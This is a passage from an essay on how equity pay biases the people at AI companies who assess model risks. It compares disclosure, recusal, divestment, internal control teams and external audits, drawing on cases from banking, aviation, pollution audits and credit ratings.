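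Cost is therefore a poor reason for a large AI company not to do this. Deciding who the 100 people are is harder. A researcher who spends one week a year on a biology test is an assessor for that week, and so is the executive who edits the summary. If the company defines the group narrowly, people with stock will still shape the result. A wider definition will require it to pay cash to many people who seldom assess anything, and will make staff hesitate to join or leave the group.

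### Disclosure

A company that wants to do less than this can have its assessors disclose their stock. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure, however much they differ otherwise.

Disclosure works only if readers can judge how much a financial interest has affected the advice and correct for it. Suppose a regulator reads that a model broke into 10% of the test systems, and learns that the assessor owns $4.15 million of her employer's stock. The right figure could be 10% if she was impartial or 35% if she wasn't, and he can't tell which from her shareholding. If he adds five percentage points to the figure in every such report, he will be unfair to impartial assessors and still trust some biased ones far too much.

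The regulator will probably also correct too little. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses moved towards that year, although everyone could see that it had nothing to do with Attila. A regulator who starts from 10% is in a similar position, except that his figure might be right.

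Disclosure can also make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in jars, and those who disclosed their conflict of interest gave more biased advice. The paper suggests that advisers who have warned their listeners feel less guilty about misleading them, and may exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect. The listeners did discount the advice, but not by enough. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

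Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, got the same result with a different task and then changed one feature. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled. The person she advised saw only nine dots and earned $5 for guessing the total to within ten. In the first experiment, the adviser earned $10 if that person's guess was at least 100 too high, and she could not avoid this conflict. In the second, she could choose to earn $5 for an accurate guess instead.

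| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser could not avoid the conflict** | | |
| Average advice, dots above the true number | 29 | 92 |
| Average guess, dots above the true number | 14 | 100 |
| **Adviser could refuse the conflict** | | |
| Advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| Average advice, dots above the true number | 62 | 8 |
| Guesses within ten dots of the true number | 14% | 35% |

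Disclosure made advice worse when advisers couldn't avoid the conflict of interest, and the people they advised did worse even though they reported trusting the advice less. When advisers could refuse the conflict, disclosure led many more of them to do so, and their advice was better on average. The pattern was the same in a third experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers, where 39% accepted the conflict if nobody would know, compared with 16% if they had to disclose it and 23% if they could choose whether to disclose it.

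Most assessors at AI companies are in the first position, because equity comes with the job. Making them disclose it might therefore do no good, or some harm. The harm could well be smaller than in the experiment, though, where the advisers knew the right answer and many of them were lying. If an assessor sincerely reads her logs as 10%, she isn't lying, so disclosure can't make her feel less guilty about it. Cain and Banker (2020) point out in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that deliberate lying in experiments can also make disclosure look more effective than it is. They think disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and that a disclosed conflict remains dangerous in a field such as medicine.

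*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy's study of agents with a reputation to protect, suggests that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where agents compete for clients. But a customer who distrusts Anthropic's assessment of Claude can't take the same model to a rival assessor with the same access.

The experiments suggest combining disclosure with a real choice. A company could offer every assessor cash or stock of equal value, and publish how many of the people who worked on each report had taken the stock. We don't know how many would refuse it, because the advisers in the experiments gave up only the chance of a few dollars. Carlsmith publicly disclosed his conflict of interest and accepted the equity, though he could have refused it.

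### Recusal

Judges with a financial interest in a case usually step aside and let another judge hear it. An assessor who owns their employer's stock could do the same, but the replacement would have the same conflict if every qualified colleague also owns the stock.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when it heard a dispute about federal judges' pay in which every federal judge had an interest. It decided the case under the "rule of necessity", which allows a judge with a conflict of interest to decide a case if otherwise nobody could. An AI company would find it hard to rely on this rule, because it chose to pay everyone in stock and could pay them another way.

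Partial recusal is more practical. A company might exclude anyone who holds more than $1 million of its stock, or who plans to sell within three months. If 100 assessors include 60 above the limit, the other 40 could do the work. But the 60 probably joined earlier and know the most about the tests, so the company would lose much of its expertise to replace large conflicts with smaller ones. The remaining 40 would also tend to be junior, with more unvested stock relative to their savings and more to fear from an angry manager.

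Recusal is much more useful when some of a company's assessors are paid in cash. If 20 of the 100 own no stock, the company could have them make the disputed decisions, such as whether to count a restarted run as a success, while the other 80 write the tests and explain the logs. This would cost about $12 million a year at $600,000 each. The 80 could still influence the result through their explanations, but they would have to persuade someone who doesn't share their financial interest.

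### Divestment in American law

The United States government makes many of its employees choose between keeping an investment and working on matters that affect it. Under section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, an executive branch official commits a crime if she takes part personally and substantially in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The law also counts the financial interests of her spouse, her minor children, and any organisation with which she is negotiating for a job. She could therefore break the law by testing an AI company's model while negotiating for a job there, even if she owned no shares in the company.

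She can comply by standing aside or by selling her stock. She can also get a waiver if a senior official decides that her interest is too small to affect her work. Outside experts on advisory committees can get a separate waiver if the government particularly needs their expertise. Some agencies are stricter. The FDA bars many of its employees from owning stock in the companies it regulates, regardless of which products the employees work on.

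The law exempts small holdings. Under a limit set in 2002, an official may work on a matter that directly involves a company if her family holds no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded stock. For general rules that affect a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all the affected companies. At $83 a share, $15,000 would buy 180 shares of Anthropic, and a 5% fall would cost their owner $750. The assessor with 50,000 shares holds more than 270 times the limit. OpenAI's shares wouldn't qualify for the exemption because they aren't publicly traded.

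Selling stock can lead to a large tax bill, which the government also helps officials defer. Suppose an official paid $3 each for 50,000 shares that are now worth $83 each. If she sold them, her gain would be $4 million, and at a combined federal rate of 23.8% she would owe $952,000 in tax. If the Office of Government Ethics gives her a "certificate of divestiture" before she sells, she can move the money into government bonds or a permitted diversified fund within 60 days and defer the tax until she sells those.

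An assessor at a private company can't get one. Congress could extend the relief to her, and would have good reason to if it ever required her to sell. The problem is smaller for RSUs, because the holder generally owes income tax when the RSUs vest, whether or not she sells. If she sells the shares the same day, there is hardly any further gain to tax.

Researchers who receive money from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, face a looser rule. Since 2012 they have had to tell their institution about any interest in an outside company worth more than $5,000, counting both stock and a year's payments. If the company is private, they must report any stock at all. The institution then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If so, it has to manage the conflict, for example by disclosing it publicly, appointing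 an independent monitor, taking the researcher off the project or having her sell the stock.

These rules seem well suited to assessors, except that they don't count a researcher's shares in her own institution if it is a business. They would therefore not cover an assessor's stock in her employer. The drafters were mainly concerned with professors who have a stake in an outside company. A version for AI would have to remove the exception, and would then cover nearly everyone at an AI company.

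The federal rule for officials also achieves more than it would at an AI company. A government scientist who sells her drug stocks no longer depends on any drug company for money, but an assessor who sells her Anthropic shares still gets her salary from Anthropic. Outsiders would know that she no longer has shares that could profit from a good result, but they couldn't see any more of her evidence.

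### How would an assessor sell?

The simplest arrangement is never to give new assessors stock. Arrangements for current assessors are harder, because much of their equity is unvested or subject to restrictions on sale.

An assessor can't sell the 20,000 shares she hasn't yet earned. The company could cancel them and promise her $1.66 million in cash instead, on the same dates. This would cost less than it seems, because the company could sell the shares to somebody else. But if she still loses the unpaid cash when the company dismisses her, she has as much reason as before to avoid a quarrel with her manager. To remove that reason, the company would have to pay her at once, or guarantee the money if it dismisses her within, say, two years of an unwelcome report.

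Her other 30,000 shares are vested, but most fall under Anthropic's staged limits on employee sales. The company could ask its banks to release assessors from these limits, or buy the shares itself, as private companies do in tender offers. Either way, it should set the date and method of sale before the next assessment begins. Otherwise she might sell just after seeing an alarming result, and a sale meant to remove a conflict of interest would become insider dealing.

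She would also bear the risk of bad timing. If Anthropic had made her sell 50,000 shares in April at $25.91, she would have received $1.3 million and missed about $2.9 million of gains by the listing. She could reasonably feel cheated, and the next candidate might refuse the job. Selling in equal parts over a year would reduce the risk of selling everything at a low price, but she would keep part of the conflict of interest until the last sale.

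If a researcher sells her stock and buys shares in a competitor, she gains when her employer delays a model, so she has a reason to be too strict. Someone who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic and keeps her OpenAI shares has this incentive from her first day. If the researcher instead buys stock in Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, she has a weaker version of her original financial interest. Carlsmith, who already held stocks in public companies connected to AI, noted that employees can affect their own company's value much more directly.

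A broad fund solves most of this. Suppose she puts $4.15 million into a fund that holds 2% of its money in her employer. A 5% fall in the employer's stock would then cost her about $4,150, one fiftieth of what it would have cost her before. She would still have some exposure to AI through the fund's other companies, as almost everyone with a pension does.

Politicians sometimes use a blind trust, in which a trustee manages their money without telling them what he buys. This works badly for an assessor, because she knows what she put in. If she puts in 50,000 shares of Anthropic, she has the same financial interest in the company until she learns that the trustee has sold them. For this reason, federal rules generally treat the original holdings as a conflict until the trustee reports that they are gone. The trust is therefore only a slow way to sell her shares, and she can't put unvested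 stock into it.

An assessor's future holdings are a bigger concern than her past ones. If she has sold all her stock, she may still feel loyal to the company that made her rich, but she no longer loses money by being strict. If she expects to move to a product team next year and receive $2 million of stock there, a high share price might not help her, but she could lose the job if she gets a reputation for being difficult. A company could reduce this problem by guaranteeing her a comparable post, or by making former assessors wait a year before they receive stock.

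A badly designed bonus could easily undo the benefits of paying in cash. If an assessor gets $200,000 when the company meets its revenue target or ships a model on time, she has much the same interest as a shareholder. A bonus linked to the share price might be even worse than shares, since Schneider found, oddly, that such bonuses made internal auditors more lenient while owning stock did not.

Paying researchers for raising alarms has the opposite fault. One participant in the 2024 discussion suggested paying evaluators nothing until they proved a danger, then giving them a huge prize. Another replied that this would exclude anyone without savings and might leave the rest dependent on other people's money. It would also reward an assessor for flagging every model, since she would face no penalty for a false alarm. Another participant made an attractive suggestion, "windfall equity", which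 would pay out only if AI safely made the world much better. But someone would have to decide whether that had happened, and an employee who was sure her company was the responsible one would still want it to win.

A fixed salary seems best. A company could add a modest bonus for careful work, judged by people who don't know whether the researcher's findings were welcome. Even this bonus needs caution, because paying the agents in the E-Settle experiment for accuracy didn't make them impartial.

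None of these arrangements covers the people who read her report and decide what to do about it. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so a 5% fall in the share price would reduce each stake by at least $1 billion. The founders could hardly move to cash pay, because bringing all seven stakes below $15,000 would require the company to find buyers for more than $140 billion of stock, and the founders would lose much of their control over the company. A rule could more easily give the final decision to someone else than make the founders sell their shares.

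## Would a separate internal team be enough?

A company could leave employees' equity pay unchanged and assign its model assessments to a control function, a unit that checks the rest of the company. It could then tell regulators that an independent team had assessed the model. The value of that assurance would depend on what the team was independent of.

### Four kinds of independence

Calling a team "independent" often means that its head reports to someone other than the executive whose product is waiting for release, such as the board. But it can also mean that the team's pay doesn't depend on the company's success, that nobody can dismiss its members for an unwelcome finding, or that the team can stop a release. A team can have any one of these kinds of independence without the others.

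Suppose the assessor who tested the twenty hardened systems moves to a new team that reports to the board. If the company still pays her in stock, a delayed release costs her as much as before. If it pays her in cash but the head of product can shrink her team next year, she still has a reason to be careful about what she writes. If her job is safe but the chief executive can release the model over her objection, she can write what she thinks, but it may make no difference. If she can stop a release but the chief executive can replace her, her successor can approve the model.

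These protections also deal with different problems. Cash pay might reduce a researcher's unconscious bias, job security makes bad news safer to report, and the reporting line affects whose wishes she learns to anticipate. The power to stop a release matters when her report is right and her superiors would rather ignore it.

### Bank risk managers

The law has required banks to deal with a similar problem. In April 2009, after the financial crisis, the international body now called the Financial Stability Board published its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*. Under these principles, banks should make their risk-control staff independent, give them appropriate authority, and pay them "in a manner that is independent of the business areas they oversee".

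The European Union put this into law in its Capital Requirements Directive of 2013. Banks must pay control staff for meeting the goals of their own function, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". The directive also lets a bank's head of risk go directly to the board, though it doesn't give her a general veto over what the bank does. The bank can't remove her without the approval of the board in its supervisory role.

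Paul Moore's case shows why a head of risk might want that protection. Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the bank had dismissed him after he warned that it was growing too fast. HBOS disputed this, and KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, had investigated his claims and rejected them in 2005, three years before HBOS needed a rescue.

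The rule on pay works well in a bank with many businesses. Suppose a risk manager with a $100,000 bonus blocks a trade that would have raised one trading desk's profit by 10%, and that desk earns 2% of the bank's profit. She loses $10,000 if her bonus depends on the desk's profit, but only $200 if it depends on the whole bank's. But a company such as Anthropic has roughly one business, so tying an assessor's pay to the company instead of the model would hardly reduce her conflict of interest.

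The European bank rules don't stop control staff from receiving stock, either. At larger banks, the people who manage control functions must generally take at least half of any bonus in shares or similar instruments, and wait years for much of it, so that they care about losses that appear later. European guidelines limit the effect by recommending that control staff receive mostly fixed pay. An AI company could therefore copy these rules and still give its senior assessors stock.

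There is fairly good evidence that strong risk managers help, but we can learn little from it about the effect of their pay. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether she was among the five best-paid, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it.

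Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, in which case the officers deserve less credit for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this by following banks from 1995 to 2010, and the link between powerful risk officers and lower risk remained. But their score measures a risk officer's standing, and it rises with her pay. The score can't be used to determine whether she would have done better without shares.

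*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had better share returns during the crisis. This is encouraging, although shareholders' returns are an odd measure of success for an assessor whose main concern is harm to other people.

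### Boeing's engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and authorises some of the manufacturers' engineers to make safety findings on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. The FAA used to choose these people itself. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and managed its own.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated. Its final report, published in 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, a result he considered catastrophic. Some of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about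 the result, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

The committee also published figures from a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the authorised employees who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators likewise found signs of undue pressure and suggested that conflicting priorities might be the cause. The inquiries dealt mostly with schedules, costs and the engineers' double role, and hardly at all with stock. An AI company that paid its assessors in cash instead of equity could still have all the same problems.

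Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each authorised employee individually and give them advisers they can consult freely, and managers who interfere with these employees can be fined. Boeing also reorganised the unit and improved its reporting line. In February 2024, five years after the second crash, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that the new structure reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and decisions about whom to lay off first.

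AI assessors have less support than Boeing's engineers had even before the crashes. The engineers applied public rules on behalf of a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas an AI assessor applies thresholds that her employer wrote and can change.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little independence, since the chief executive or a delegate picks its members and can decide without them. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, is much stronger. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorney general of Delaware that this committee could require safeguards, including halting a release. The company's directors also had to set aside shareholders' financial interests when they considered safety and security.

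The committee's chair at the time, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI but not on the company's board. This gives the committee a separate reporting line and the power to stop a release. But its members are part-time and depend on what the staff tell them. If an assessor with OpenAI stock has sincerely reported the 10% reading and put the disputed runs in an appendix, the committee may see no reason to stop the release.

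Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own leaders. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* named several bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The councils' leaders have included the company's co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, so the councils are not separate from the business. According to the Wall Street Journal, DeepMind had spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

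DeepMind's staff hold Alphabet stock, so they have less at stake in any one model, but that wouldn't help a council member who disagreed with the chief executive.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

The Responsible Scaling Officer has a central role in Anthropic's safety policy. In October 2024, co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Kaplan has about 242 million shares, including some options, according to prospectus figures that Financial Express published. He probably has more authority within the company than a hired risk officer would, and more to lose from a delay than any assessor who reports to him.

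The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more ambitious attempt at independence. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped design it, describes a group of experts who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. Anthropic intends the trust to have five members. Its members include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

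Anthropic's prospectus calls the trustees "financially disinterested", meaning they have no financial stake in the company. The phrase doesn't cover the directors they elect, and public companies commonly pay directors partly in stock. Merton's norm of disinterestedness is about institutions, so what the trustees can see and do also matters.

The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and it advises the company on major decisions about AI risk. But it can't directly dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy.

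If the trustees thought that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it. If the company ignored them, they could replace the directors they had elected, and the new directors could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing directors is a drastic way to settle an argument about a few test runs, and the model could easily be released first. The power is probably more useful as a threat, since a chief executive has a reason to listen to trustees who choose most of his board.

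The trust hasn't always had a working majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board of seven seats in early October, four of which belonged to the trust. One of those four was vacant, so the trust's directors could at most tie the others three to three, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) says that the board's safety and risk committee is made up of two of the trust's directors: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It also says that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations committee. She is a co-founder with about 241 million shares.

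The trust's record is hard to judge from outside. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists this change among the critics' complaints. The trust didn't prevent it, but the trustees may have agreed with it or objected privately and lost.

### Who can overrule the trustees?

The founders gained a separate source of power before the listing. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no special share for them. A later draft added one. Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

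| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One vote per share | Full |
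| N | Strategic business partners | Generally none | Full |

The seven founders own about 9% of the company but have 50.1% of the general vote when most of them agree. Otherwise, their special share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. Their power can last a long time. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the company takes back the share 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 days in a row.

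The founders can't use the Class F share to remove the trust's directors, because it carries no vote on them. But Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from a close reading of the prospectus, that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E shares pay employees nothing, but most employees who hold them also own Class A shares or options.

Anthropic described an override before the listing, when it introduced the trust in 2023. It said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, objected that the details were secret and that the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. As of October 2026, the trust agreement still wasn't public, according to loops.

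The trustees could make mistakes too, which is a reasonable argument for letting somebody overrule them. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it accepted an independent board that it couldn't easily remove. Fortune (2026) reports that seven American states later sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings as a result of the arrangement. One critic told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it harmed Unilever.

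However, the people who can overrule Anthropic's trustees would lose money if the trustees' caution lowered the share price. Suppose the trust's directors delay a model and the share price falls 5% from $83. The trustees would lose nothing, but an employee with 50,000 shares would lose $207,500 and Kaplan would lose about $1 billion. A company could avoid this problem by giving the power to overrule the trustees to a court or a public official instead.

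Employees can also overrule a board even when they have no formal power over it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which controlled the company and had no duty to make money for shareholders, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune describes. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that the staff held valuable equity in OpenAI.

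The staff may have had other reasons, such as loyalty to Altman or anger at a board that hardly explained itself. The board also hadn't accused him of releasing a dangerous model. So this case doesn't prove that employees would revolt over a safety decision, but it shows that a board's formal power can have little effect if everyone else is ready to leave.

Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that an AI company depends on money, computing power and expertise, and that whoever supplies them can put pressure on the directors who formally control it. Even directors who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Weiss adds that outsiders usually know less than the founders, so they may miss a danger that a conflicted insider would spot.

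This is a serious problem for part-time trustees, but it doesn't make the trust useless. A single manager may be able to remove an assessor, while overruling the trust would apparently take many people acting together, and some of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. The trust would be much more useful if it had a few full-time experts of its own who could read the logs.

### The European code of practice

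The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a rule on assessors' incentives. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against makers of such models since August 2026.

In the code's chapter on safety and security, companies promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". One indicator of such a culture is that the company sets incentives, and gives risk staff enough independence, to "encourage an unbiased assessment of the systemic risks". Others are that staff feel able to raise concerns and that the company doesn't retaliate against those who do.

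The clause is worded broadly enough to cover stock but doesn't mention it. It is also only an example of good practice, so a company could pay all its assessors in stock and argue that its culture was healthy for other reasons. The bank rules are much more specific about whose performance may affect a risk manager's pay.

The code presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who supports and monitors its risk work isn't also in charge of research or product development. Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could still meet this condition by giving the code's monitoring role to someone else, or it could comply with the code in another way.

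A company that took the clause on incentives seriously could set up a team with all four kinds of independence. It might pay 20 assessors in cash and have them report to the board's safety committee. No manager could dismiss them or cut their pay without the committee's approval. If they objected to a release, the company would delay it for 30 days while the committee examined the logs, and the committee could overrule them only by giving written reasons.

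This team would probably do better than the present arrangements. But its members could still favour the company, as the agents on a flat fee favoured their clients in the E-Settle experiment. A regulator would also have to take the company's word that the 20 assessors had seen all the evidence and that the committee had good reasons for overruling them.

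## Would external sign-off be enough?

A regulator who doubts a company's assessment of its own model could ask an outside body to check it. Under external sign-off, the company cannot go ahead with the model until that body has approved the assessment. This resembles the checking that Merton thought made science reliable, provided the checkers don't share the company's interests. They may well share those interests if the company picks and pays them.

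### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator, which can close a plant or cut off its electricity. In the usual system, the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

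Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed degrees in four subjects, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about $480 on average for a report, and auditors and plants said one could cost as little as $200. Measuring everything properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800.

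Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years, while the rest carried on as before.

Plants in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also rewarded accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter got $800, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

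Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants in the usual system without warning their auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

| | Usual system | New system |
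|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so the drop wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

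Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Accurate reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

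### Which part of the reform worked?

We can't tell how much each part of the new system contributed, because every plant in it got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately. They also thought some parts would do little alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no re-checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If re-checks are the only change, a lenient auditor still gets more business from the plants. Random assignment won't produce good measurements if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them.

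When the rewards for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. That suggests the rewards helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Re-checks may also have helped by themselves. After the colleges re-checked a plant in the usual system, its auditor's firm reported more accurately at other plants in that system, perhaps because it realised those might be checked too.

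A government that copied only the flat fee would therefore have little reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports. Even the whole package might achieve less than it did in Gujarat, since the experiment lasted only two years and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

The evidence applies only partly to AI. As far as anyone reported, the Gujarat auditors owned no stock in the plants, so the experiment provides evidence about fees and future business, not equity. Many of the auditors also seem to have invented numbers, whereas an AI evaluator may sincerely misread an ambiguous log. A second measurement exposes an invented number, but it can't settle whether a restarted run should count as a success. Rewards for accuracy may also be less useful, since they didn't make the agents in the E-Settle experiment impartial.

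Even so, re-checks would help with AI. Suppose an outside team picks four runs at random, the same 20% as in Gujarat, from the assessor's test on twenty hardened systems. Five of the twenty runs were open to dispute, so there is a 72% chance that the team picks at least one of them. It could then ask how the company scored the others. The team would need the original logs, not just the company's summary.

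### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but today the borrower usually pays. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Standard & Poor's charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. They rose to match Moody's after Standard & Poor's started charging borrowers.

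Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of a company differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of CDOs, which are investments made from bundles of debt. The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. None of these studies assigned payment at random, and Griffin and Tang's two teams may have differed in skill as well as in incentives. But the Standard & Poor's case is fairly persuasive, because the agency changed who paid it and its ratings could be compared with Moody's.

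Financial auditors face a stricter rule about stock. Under the SEC's rules, an accounting firm isn't independent of a client if anyone working on the audit, anyone supervising them or any of their immediate family owns the client's stock directly. The rule makes no exception for small holdings, unlike the rule for American officials, which has a $15,000 limit. An employee who judges whether an AI company's model could break into a power station may own $4 million of the company's stock, though owning even one share would bar someone from auditing its accounts.

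But the ban needs enforcing. In 2000 an investigation at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that nearly half of its partners had reported at least one breach of independence rules, and many of these breaches were investments in clients.

The ban also doesn't cover an auditor's other financial interests. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, so its auditors had a reason to keep the client even if they owned no Enron shares. After Enron collapsed, Congress made a committee of the client's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and set up a new body to inspect audits. Duflo and colleagues report that three former heads of the SEC also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. The company still pays its auditor, and in every market Duflo and colleagues knew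 of, the audited business hired its own auditor.

### METR, Apollo and the UK institute

The equivalent questions for an outside evaluator of AI models are who chooses it, who pays it, who can end its access and whether it can stop a release.

METR relies mainly on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it a large amount of free use of their models. Apollo Research also tests advanced models for AI companies, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks them to pay the market rate, as they would in established industries. Apollo refuses work if the fee depends on the result, and turns down separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company must recuse themselves from evaluating it. Recusal is more practical at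 an outside evaluator than inside an AI company, because the evaluator doesn't pay its staff in the AI company's stock.

A fixed fee still leaves an evaluator with a reason to please clients who might hire it again. In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront, so a borrower could no longer wait for a good rating before paying. But a borrower who disliked the rating could go to another agency next time. An AI company can likewise pay Apollo in full for a harsh report and then not hire it again.

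British taxpayers fund AISI, so it doesn't need an AI company's fee or a donor's approval. But the British government does want good relations with the industry. The essay *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, points out that AISI's work with Google DeepMind is part of a wider partnership on "accelerating safe and beneficial AI progress". AISI says it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe, so its reports can inform somebody else's decision but don't amount to approval.

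| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who can end its access? | Can it stop the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring another firm | No, but the regulator can |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Not the plant | No, but the regulator can |
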